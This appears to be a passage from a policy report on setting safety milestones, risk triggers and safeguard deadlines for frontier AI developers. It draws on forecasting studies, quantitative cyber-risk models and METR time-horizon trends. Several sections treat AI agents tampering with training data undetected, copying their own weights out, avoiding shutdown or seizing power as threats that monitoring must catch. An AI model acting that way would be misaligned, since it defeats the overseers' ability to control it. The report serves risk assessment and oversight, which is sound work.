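To show that both promises can be kept, Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and capability stays constant. The lab then follows the full-speed path exactly, one year late.

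The second phase takes a smaller share of the lab's compute because the total keeps growing. After a year the lab has four times as much, so an eighth of it can do the research that would have taken half at the start. The other seven eighths can stay in safety research, and no compute goes to customers until month 30.

On this path the lab is advancing at full pace when it reaches the final model, which doubles the hazard in Gan's scenario. The lab therefore needs one more halving than the minimum above, or S = 4.74 in total. If safety research is 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value, the first year provides 1.96 and the remaining 18 months provide 2.78, which is exactly enough. If it is more productive, the lab exceeds the requirement. Between 0.57 and 0.69, a better policy might work, but Gan hasn't found one or shown that none exists.

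With productivity at 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the original full-speed scenario. At the fitted productivity, it leaves a 2 percent chance. That is far lower than the ceiling guarantees, because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end.

Under this policy, customers lose all the services they would have received in the first two years, and 13 percent of the services' value over five years. Value here is an index of how much computing customers get and how good the models are, which Gan doesn't translate into revenue. The five-year loss looks small mainly because compute keeps doubling, so services in the later years are worth much more than those lost at the start. If the lab goes back to using 5 percent of its compute for safety after the first year and gives the spare compute to customers, the five-year loss falls to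 4.7 percent, but the policy then works only if productivity is at least 1.08 times the fitted value.

Better evidence about productivity would lower the cost. If a government could rule out productivity below the fitted value, it could let the lab learn for 7.5 months and then keep about 39 percent of its compute for customers, at a five-year cost of 4.1 percent. This policy leaves an 8 percent risk rather than 2 percent because it is designed to only just meet the ceiling.

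The policy relies on compute quadrupling during a year in which the lab earns nothing from customers, and Gan assumes this growth will happen. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan notes that Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well in advance, so a year's growth may already be on order. It is much less clear who would pay for 30 months of such growth.

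Learning first also depends on lessons from the first model still protecting against much stronger ones. If half the knowledge becomes useless over the takeoff period, the policy needs a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69, while the theoretical minimum is 0.49. The whole calculation also excludes risk after month 30, on the assumption that a top-expert-dominating AI still under human control can help align its successors.

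### Required progress by date

A requirement for month 30 doesn't help much in deciding at month 20 whether a lab is on course. In an appendix, Gan applies the same test at every level of capability. When the lab reaches a given level, its safety knowledge must be at least ln(h / c), where h is now the hazard of operating a model at that level. The deadline sets the latest month in which the lab may reach that level. Filling in his formulas for the hazard and the arrival dates gives the first four columns below, with safety knowledge measured in halvings.

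| Part of the capability range covered | Month at full speed | Latest month under the deadline | Halvings needed for that level | Halvings needed to stay on course for month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.0 | 23.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 15.1 | 27.1 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 29.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 18.0 | 30.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The fourth column is misleading on its own because the requirement rises from two halvings to almost six in the last three months, and at the fitted productivity even a lab that does only safety research can manage just one halving in that time. The lab therefore needs safety knowledge before about month 24, when the column first shows a requirement. The last column corrects for this by working back from month 30 at the fastest possible rate of learning. A lab that has made only two halvings by month 23 can no longer comply by month 30, so the government knows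 seven months in advance that it will have to give up the ceiling or the deadline.

The schedule combines the two kinds of milestone. Each requirement in the fourth column is tied to a level of capability, so it is due when the lab reaches that level, and no later than the month listed. All the figures are minimums. A lab that develops at full pace needs one more halving at each level, and one that spends compute on capability research after month 23 has to be further ahead than the last column shows. With productivity at 0.69, learn-then-replay is far ahead of the requirements for most of the schedule and loses its margin only at the final model. By month 27 it has made about 6.2 halvings, when three are required.

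Assessors can't count halvings, so these have to be translated into a result they can observe. The hypothetical company from earlier could do this if undetected tampering were the only route to catastrophe. Suppose its present monitoring would miss 40 percent of the final model's tampering attempts. After a 57-fold cut, it could miss only 0.7 percent by month 30. Two halvings would reduce the misses to 10 percent. In practice there are other routes to catastrophe, and the company would have to run this test on a stand-in for a model that doesn't exist yet.

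### Changing the inputs

The 75 percent risk at full speed is the most conspicuous judgment in the model, and many people would put it lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which estimated a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates don't cover the same period as the AI Futures Project's figure, so the comparison is loose. When he reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, both thresholds stayed the same, at 0.57 and 0.69.

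This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Gan chose a new ceiling each time so that it would use up the 12 months of delay. The ceiling fell in step with the hazard, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018. The ratio between the two stayed at 57, and nothing else in the calculation changed. If a government kept the original ceiling and the full-speed risk was 25 percent, the lab would need about a 12-fold cut, and a productivity of 0.35 could be enough. The fraction 0.57 therefore depends on how Gan chose the ceilings, and a government with a fixed ceiling can't use it.

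He also doubled the takeoff period to 36 months, which gives 48 months with the permitted delay.

| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Final model's hazard without safety knowledge, per month | 2.82 | 9.08 |
| Ceiling for three companies, per month | 0.0492 | 0.0358 |
| Lowest productivity that could work | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Productivity at which learn-then-replay works | 0.69 | 0.59 |
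| Five-year loss of customer services under that policy | 13% | 43% |

The extra time lowers the thresholds only a little. The model still assumes that a full-speed lab runs a 75 percent risk, even though the lab now has twice as long to learn about safety, so the dangers it faces without that learning must be greater. The final model needs about eight halvings instead of 5.8. Customers also wait until month 48, which explains most of the higher cost.

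The drop from 75 to 40 percent deserves more attention than the 75 percent does, because Gan's figure for productivity depends entirely on it. If the AI Futures Project had guessed that its regime would lower the risk only to 60 percent, the fitted productivity would be 3.6 percent a month instead of 8.3. With the ceiling unchanged, the formulas would then give a minimum learning time of 31.5 months, and both promises would fail even if the fitted value were exactly right. Nobody could say with much confidence whether 40 or 60 percent is the better guess.

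Other inputs are Gan's own assumptions. One is that half of all safety learning depends on dedicated compute. If only a fifth of it does, putting everything into safety research speeds up learning by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.74, and the minimum time at the same ceiling rises from 17.2 to about 28 months. The compute shares are also assumptions, but a company can look up its own figures. In the companion paper, Gan compares the assumed shares with what Anthropic has reported. During one week in 2026, safety took about 6 percent of the company's research compute, compared with 9 percent in the model (5 parts out of 55). Paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of its spending on compute, compared with 45 percent in the model.

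Nobody has measured safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers can only measure other things, such as how many papers they publish or how often a monitoring system catches a planted attack. Gan mentions Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's argument that safety research achieves much more with today's models than it could with those of a few years ago. Gan treats this as a reason for optimism, not as a number a regulator can use. To promise both Gan's ceiling and a delay of at most one year, a government would need evidence that productivity is at least 0.57 times the fitted value. It would need evidence of at least 0.69 times that value before it had a known way to keep the promise. If it can't establish any minimum productivity, it can't guarantee any fixed ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard.

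## Choosing an indicator and the score that should trigger action

Regulators can't observe the hazard rate and developers can't measure safety productivity, so both have to work with indicators. They must decide what to measure and which result should trigger action. They can easily get only one of these right. A test can be an excellent sign of danger even though nobody knows which score is dangerous, and an exact cut-off is useless if the test has little to do with the danger.

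### Ranking indicators by value of information

A good indicator is one whose result would change an informed person's estimate of the risk. Its value of information is the size of that change, averaged over the possible results. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, calculate it as

value of information = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no).

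P(yes) and P(no) are the person's probabilities for the two answers. D measures how far an answer would move their estimate of the outcome they care about, from its present value p to a new value q:

D = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the answer changes nothing. Someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by the most that person could learn. This maximum is the value of being told whether the outcome will happen, which equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

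Suppose the head of research at the hypothetical company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an agent will get away with tampering in the next three years. She is considering three questions that the company could answer within one year. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Chance of tampering after "yes" | Chance of tampering after "no" | Share of maximum value |
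|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an agent tamper with training data in a staged test? | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| Will the company catch an agent copying its own weights to an outside server? | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| Will the agents beat the company's best programmer in a coding contest? | 50% | 12% | 8% | 0.7% |

For the staged test, D is 0.154 after "yes" and 0.017 after "no", so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.044. That is about 14 percent of the maximum, 0.325. To be consistent, her estimates after the two answers, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the 10 percent she started from (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%).

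Catching an agent copying its weights would alarm her most, but she thinks it very unlikely, so a year without a case would barely reassure her. Either result is plausible in the coding contest, but neither would change her view much. The staged test is the best of the three indicators because it has a reasonable chance of changing her view.

### Conditional trees

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for good questions to ask about early signs that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.

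Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewees estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise their estimate a lot. They picked one event, supposed that it had happened, and repeated the process for a later date. This produced a conditional tree, a chain of events with a new probability of extinction attached to each.

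The researchers rewrote the events as 75 questions with precise criteria, so that people could later agree on the answers. One question is whether AI will disempower people through administration by 2030. The answer is yes if, for example, AI systems freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for over a year, or keep at least 5 percent of its voting-age citizens out of a national election.

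Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of extinction. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

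A value nine times larger can still be small. The best question from the interviews had 6.3 percent of the maximum value, and the best platform question had 0.28 percent. The sample was also very small, and some of the forecasts took no more than a minute each. The scores measure how much the forecasters expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

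A more basic problem with using the ranking to set milestones is that its top question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. That would change many people's minds, but a trigger should go off before the deaths. A developer therefore has to first limit the list to things it can measure in advance, then rank them. The interviewers also noticed that experts tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more probable ones, which are often what a developer can test.

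A high value of information also doesn't show that the event causes the outcome. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI disempowered people through administration. This surprised a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who thought such a shock might make extinction less likely by pushing governments to take the risk seriously. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that a similar group in another of its studies thought a series of escalating AI disasters would lower the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave. A trigger doesn't have to cause the danger, but people have to agree on whether a given result is good or bad news. Here, changing the type of disaster may have been enough to reverse the answer.

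### What a single indicator can settle

An indicator that is informative for one person may not reduce disagreement between two people. A related measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute used this measure in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree try to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. They read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. Over the project, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent.

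The participants also searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their views most. One of the best would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the median pair on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. A low figure is partly to be expected, because if people knew of a question whose answer would probably settle their dispute, they would already disagree less.

One of the strongest questions was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find a model that could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if several more years of progress passed without one. Apart from this, the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group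 cared about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics looked for lethal technologies and AI systems seizing power in harmful ways. Progress in many ordinary AI capabilities, which benchmarks usually measure, would have changed few minds in either group.

These results suggest that any one score is unlikely to persuade everyone that a model is dangerous. A developer could reasonably track two indicators, one that each camp takes seriously, and act when either reaches its limit. It would also help to ask about nearer outcomes than the fate of humanity in 2100. Far fewer steps separate a hacking test today from a cyberattack next year, and researchers can estimate those steps one at a time.

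### From a benchmark score to a level of risk

A model may solve 60 percent of the tasks on a hacking benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models), but that score does not directly measure how many attacks will succeed or how much damage they will do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. Estimating the harm also requires a scenario that leads from the capability to the harm, with a probability at each step.

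*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build a risk model. The following example illustrates the method with invented numbers. Criminal gangs are trying to cut off a small town's electricity supply. They have to get into the power company's office network, move from there to the machines that control the grid, and then shut down the supply.

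The modeller starts by choosing an attacker, a target and a type of attack, and then estimates four things: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed given that the earlier ones did, and how much damage a successful attack does. Multiplying them gives the expected harm:

harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × damage per success.

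Five gangs that each try four times a year make 20 attempts a year. If the three steps of an attack succeed with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the town can expect 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. We can leave out damage here by counting only successful attacks.

How finely to divide the attack is a matter of judgment. Small steps are easier to match with a test, but each extra step ties the risk model more closely to one route, and real attackers may take another. Experts may also imagine different routes when they estimate different steps, and then the combined estimate won't correspond to any possible attack.

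These first figures are a baseline that assumes attackers get no significant help from AI. Murray and colleagues take theirs from crime statistics, past cases and specialists' judgment. To check that a reviewer was paying attention, they secretly replaced three of the 12 probabilities they sent him with false ones, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, in a field with unusually good records.

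Next, the modeller chooses a benchmark for each step. The benchmark should test skills the step needs, have tasks that can be ranked by difficulty, and be hard enough that the best current models score well below the maximum. Uplift trials are more informative, but they are expensive and their results apply only to the models tested.

Experts then estimate how likely the step would be at different scores. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they assume that it is the hardest task a model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten, and that the attackers have full use of the model. They give their best guess at the step's new probability, the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss their answers, and then each expert revises their own in private. The discussion is meant to clear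 up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree.

Finally, a computer combines the answers by picking an expert at random, drawing a value for every part of the model from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible risk levels for each score. Each round uses only one expert, so a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with an optimist's in the same calculation.

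### Reading off the trigger

The developer in the example also needs a target, which risk managers call a tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. The experts judge that a model scoring 40 percent on the benchmark would double the gangs' chance of getting into the office network, and that a model scoring 60 percent would also double their chance of reaching the control machines.

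| Benchmark score | Steps that AI makes twice as likely | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| No useful help | None | 20 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.02 |
| 40% | Office network | 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| 60% | Office network and control machines | 20 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.08 |

The trigger must lie between 40 and 60 percent. If the chance of reaching the control machines rises evenly between those scores, it is 0.125 at a score of 45 percent, which brings the risk to 0.05. But the even rise is a guess, and a developer that tests its models only every few months would do better to act at 40 percent.

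The trigger also depends on what the tolerance covers. The limit of 0.05 includes the 0.02 attacks that would happen without AI. If a developer instead applied the 0.05 limit only to the risk that AI adds, the trigger would rise to about 55 percent. A limit on all cyberattacks would have to be divided among many scenarios, including this one. Murray and colleagues would have the modeller estimate the scenario's share of the wider risk and scale the limit to match.

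A more serious difficulty is that parts of the calculation affect each other. More gangs will presumably attack power companies once attacks succeed more often, but the method doesn't model this. If doubling the success rate also doubled the number of attempts, a model scoring 40 percent would lead to 0.08 successful attacks a year instead of 0.04. The right trigger would then be below 40 percent, and a developer relying on the table would act too late. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also warn that their method probably understates total damage when a few extreme attacks cause most of it, and recommend modelling those attacks separately.

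### How far the experts differed

The first trial of the approach covered a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists how likely a criminal group was to create and install working malware at a large American company. The starting figure, from professional forecasters, was 25 percent without AI. The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the fastest human team's time.

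The specialists met online for two hours and had about 15 minutes for each of five puzzles. Seven completed the exercise, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The rest thought that the models of late 2024 would raise the chance of success to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent.

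That last range is wide because the specialists worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. The published answers include five people who gave final estimates for all four of the easier puzzles, three in group A and two in group B. These are their averages:

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
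| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B replied that the puzzles are self-contained, while real malware involves many connected problems at once, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. If a developer had decided to act when the chance of success at this step reached 50 percent, Group A's answers would put the trigger between the two-hour and four-hour puzzles. Group B's estimates were still far below 50 percent at four hours.

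More puzzles of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because the groups disagreed about what the model's abilities meant even though they agreed about what it could do. Murray and colleagues conclude that evaluators need tests closer to the real task, such as experiments that measure uplift. Group A's average fell slightly between the 42-minute and two-hour puzzles. One member explained that the longer puzzle was more tedious but needed less creativity. A score based on human solving times can therefore rise without any increase in danger.

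At the end of 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published a much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, with nine complete scenarios ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They invited 43 specialists to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. Even one scenario could require 50 estimates from each person, so these specialists worked only on ransomware attacks against small businesses. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates in the role of five different security experts. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

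The estimates implied that the best models of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The calculated risk fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, but some of that drop is probably an artefact. The baseline ranges included a small chance of very large losses. The language model gave narrower ranges, which lowered the average even where it estimated that AI would make little difference.

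The researchers compared estimates from human experts and the language model on the small-business scenario. The two gave similar probabilities for individual steps, differing by 6 percent on average. The language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. These differences multiply, so an estimator who halves the number of attackers, the attempts by each and the damage per attack will arrive at an eighth of the total risk. In some comparisons, the human experts estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the language model's.

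The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One likely reason is that a probability of 0.2 can rise only fivefold, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. When estimates vary this much, a single expert can decide whether the trigger is reached. In the power company example, suppose two experts expect 20 attempts a year from gangs using the model that scores 40 percent, and a third expects 80. Their risk estimates are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16. The average is 0.08, above the tolerance of 0.05, but the median is below it. The simulation gives every expert equal weight, so its average would trigger action.

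Whether a worried minority should set the level depends on the consequences of being wrong. It seems sensible if a missed trigger could kill people and a false alarm would only delay a product. The developer should decide which average to use before it sees the estimates, since afterwards it will be tempted to choose whichever one allows the release. It also needs a rule for uneven results, because the language model sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task. A cautious rule is to act at the lowest score where the calculated risk exceeds the tolerance, even if the risk falls again at higher scores.

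Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They hope that publishing specific figures will let experts see exactly where they disagree. Comparisons within a scenario seem more useful than the totals, since they can show a defender, for instance, which steps AI is most likely to make easier. The four main parts of the model contributed about equally to the uncertainty in each scenario, so improving any one estimate, such as the number of attackers, would still leave the total very uncertain.

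Experience can correct these models when they cover common crimes. If a model predicts ten times as much ransomware damage and the yearly figures don't change, the modellers know something is wrong. For rare attacks, this check takes too long. In the power company example, AI might quadruple the risk from 0.02 to 0.08 successful attacks a year, but they would still be 12 or 13 years apart on average. By the time the record showed the increase, the benchmark and the models would be long out of date.

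### Turning a capability score into a required safeguard

An if-then commitment requires safeguards when a model reaches the trigger, and developers can use a risk model to estimate how strong those safeguards need to be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting thresholds in pairs, one for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. These are proxies for the danger and the protection, such as a benchmark score and the share of attackers that the safeguards defeat. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its threshold too.

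The two thresholds and the tolerance are tied together, so fixing any two determines the third. Let B be the risk without AI, R the risk if every attacker can use the model freely, and T the tolerance. If the safeguards stop a share s of attackers, and those attackers are then no better off than before, the risk is B + (1 − s)(R − B). Keeping this at or below T requires

s ≥ 1 − (T − B) / (R − B).

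In the power company example B is 0.02. The table gives the required share for two possible tolerances.

| Steps that AI makes twice as likely | Attacks per year with free access | Attackers to stop if T = 0.05 | Attackers to stop if T = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.04 | None | 50% |
| Two | 0.08 | 50% | 83% |
| Three | 0.16 | 79% | 93% |

The planted-alterations milestone from the first section is one half of such a pair. The other half is the chance that an agent will try to tamper, which determines how many alterations the monitoring has to catch.

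A safeguard test may count individual requests, but the table refers to attackers, and a gang that fails once can rephrase its request and try again. If every gang gets ten independent tries and 79 percent of gangs must fail at all of them, the safeguards have to block about 98 percent of tries (0.79 to the power of 1/10). A developer that blocked 79 percent of tries and thought it had met the requirement would stop fewer than one gang in ten. Real tries aren't independent, so the exact figure will differ, but a red team should still report how many determined attackers failed at every try. These safeguards also do nothing once someone has stolen the weights, so the developer needs a separate control indicator for its protection against theft.

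Campos and colleagues point out that developers can do most of this work before training a model. They can build the scenarios, set the tolerance and thresholds, and estimate which safeguards the model will need by using scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it. After training, they only have to measure the model and look for dangers that the scenarios missed. If no available safeguard is strong enough, developers can adjust only the model's capability. Campos and colleagues think this is often the case for the most serious risks, because few effective safeguards exist.

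Developers' published plans fell far short of this standard in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded them partly on whether they gave numerical thresholds for the safeguards on released models and whether a risk model justified each pair. One developer's framework scored 0 percent on the thresholds. It scored 25 percent on the justification, because it compared the remaining risk with an acceptable level but did not show in advance that its safeguards would be strong enough.

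Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. Touzet and colleagues describe one way to divide the remaining work, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and the regulator compares the results with the tolerance before an AI model may be released. When Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025, no developer had stated a tolerance in terms of probability and harm. Every developer that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it states one, and an outsider with a risk model can estimate that level by running the formula in reverse, from the safeguards to the risk. If a developer released the model that makes two steps easier, with safeguards that stop 30 percent of attackers, it would be accepting 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.062 successful attacks a year.

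## Setting dates from projections of AI capability

A developer that has chosen a trigger knows which safeguard a model will need at a given score. If the safeguard takes nine months to build, the developer must also estimate when its models will reach that score so that it knows when to start. It can use a capability trend to project a range of plausible dates, choose an early date rather than the middle one, and subtract both the time needed to build and test the safeguard and a margin for error.

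### From a time horizon to a start date

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, the group that tests models for dangerous capabilities. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how often it succeeds. It also estimates t, the time a skilled person needs for each task, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

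Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is one half, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated h at 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

Suppose a developer judges that agents could tamper with training unnoticed once their horizon reaches 167 hours, or one working month. (Nobody has shown that the danger begins there.) Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings, so

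arrival date = February 2026 + 3.8 × doubling time.

The doubling time depends on which models the trend includes. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for models released since 2023. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found about seven months (207 days in the table) for the period since 2019.

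| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours | Start of a nine-month project | Start with a three-month margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2026 | June 2026 |
| Since 2019 | 207 days | April 2028 | July 2027 | April 2027 |

These dates are projections, so they hold only if the trend continues. On the fastest trend, a developer that wanted a three-month margin should have started a month before Opus 4.6 came out. By November 2026, the start dates in the first two rows had all passed.

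The real deadlines are probably earlier still, because METR plots models by release date and a company's staff use a model before its customers do. An agent could tamper with training as soon as staff start using it. If internal use begins three months before release (an invented figure), all the start dates move three months earlier.

One projection can also produce several deadlines. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, requires the company to protect the weights from theft before it develops a model that can do much of its AI research. Measures against sabotage are due before staff use the model, and monitoring of how customers use it for AI research is due before release.

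### How far the date can move

If the estimate of the present horizon is off by a factor of two, the arrival date shifts by one doubling time, or about four months at 131 days per doubling. According to METR's March analysis, the choice of tasks alone often creates an uncertainty of that size in either direction. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public would lower Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes and delay the arrival by about three months. The choice between the trends in the table moves the date much more, by 15 months.

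METR published the 89- and 131-day figures before it corrected its method in March. An extra term had made the fitted curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The 12-hour figure already includes the correction. The longer trends hardly changed. Poleg, whose chart uses METR's results up to April 2026, lists a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days overall. The June 2027 date therefore does not change, while the slowest projection moves from April 2028 to January 2028.

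*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, also found the doubling time fairly stable. It changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the projected arrival of a capability by about five months. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

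A developer also needs new measurements to check whether its models are still on the trend. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Growing from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, a developer relying on those tasks would go more than 14 months without a reliable measurement. In November METR published results from an update with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require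 judgment than at coding.

Other evidence from the same month suggests that past trends may give dates that are too late. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

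In mid-November 2026, a developer expecting a 167-hour horizon in June 2027 would have had seven months left. At twice the pace, it would have had three and a half months, moving the date to about the start of March. METR's range gives dates from late January to late April. This conversion is rough because METR studied one company's progress on a benchmark index, not the doubling time of its models' horizons.

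Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that dates set from projections of AI capability are too early. He points to OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI, in which the length of task that AI could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. Both findings could be right, since everyday research is messier than a well-defined test. The developer has to decide whether the danger it is concerned about is more like the test or the everyday work. Tampering with a known file is perhaps closer to the test, while running a whole research programme is closer to the everyday work.

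The projected date also depends heavily on the required success rate. Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was a little over an hour, so reaching 167 hours at 80 percent success would take more than seven doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that would take until about autumn 2028. A developer worried about an agent that can try repeatedly should use the 50 percent horizon or a lower success rate. A higher rate makes sense if the danger arises only when agents are reliable enough to run most of the research. The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long, though correcting them would delay projected dates by no more than about a year. It also argues that the data can't settle the shape of the growth curve, so assuming a constant doubling time is a judgment.

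### Planning for an early date

METR's example framework includes a template where the developer enters the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its forecast for each risk. The developer sees a 10 percent chance that the capability will arrive by the 10th percentile date. If it finishes the safeguard on the 50th percentile date, it accepts an even chance of having the dangerous model before the safeguard.

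The best percentile depends on the costs of the two errors. Let a be the cost of each month that the safeguard is ready before anyone needs it, and b the cost of each month that the model exists without it. If both costs grow steadily with time, the total expected cost is lowest when the developer finishes at a date where

chance that the capability has already arrived = a / (a + b).

If a month without the safeguard is nine times as bad as a month of having it too early, the developer should plan for the 10th percentile of its projected dates. If the two are equally bad, it should plan for the median. Suppose the developer judges its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles to be January 2027, June 2027 and April 2028. With the nine-to-one ratio, it should have the safeguard ready by January 2027. It then needs a separate margin only for project delays, since the early percentile already allows for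 uncertainty about AI progress.

A long-run trend can give a date that is too late. One threshold in METR's August 2025 example framework is the ability to complete half of the machine learning projects that take experts eight hours. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by METR's measurements at the time, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, models would have reached eight hours in August 2026. Opus 4.6 passed that level in February 2026, six months before the projected date.

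The faster trend for models since 2024 would have given the right month. However, METR only calculated that trend's doubling time, 109 days on its old set of tasks, in January 2026, and the calculation included models newer than GPT-5. The comparison is also imperfect because not all of METR's tasks are machine learning projects, and Opus 4.6 falls just short of eight hours when the public tasks are excluded. Still, a developer that had planned its safeguards for August 2026 might have lacked them for half a year. Experts made a similar error in biology, expecting AI to match virologists years later than it did.

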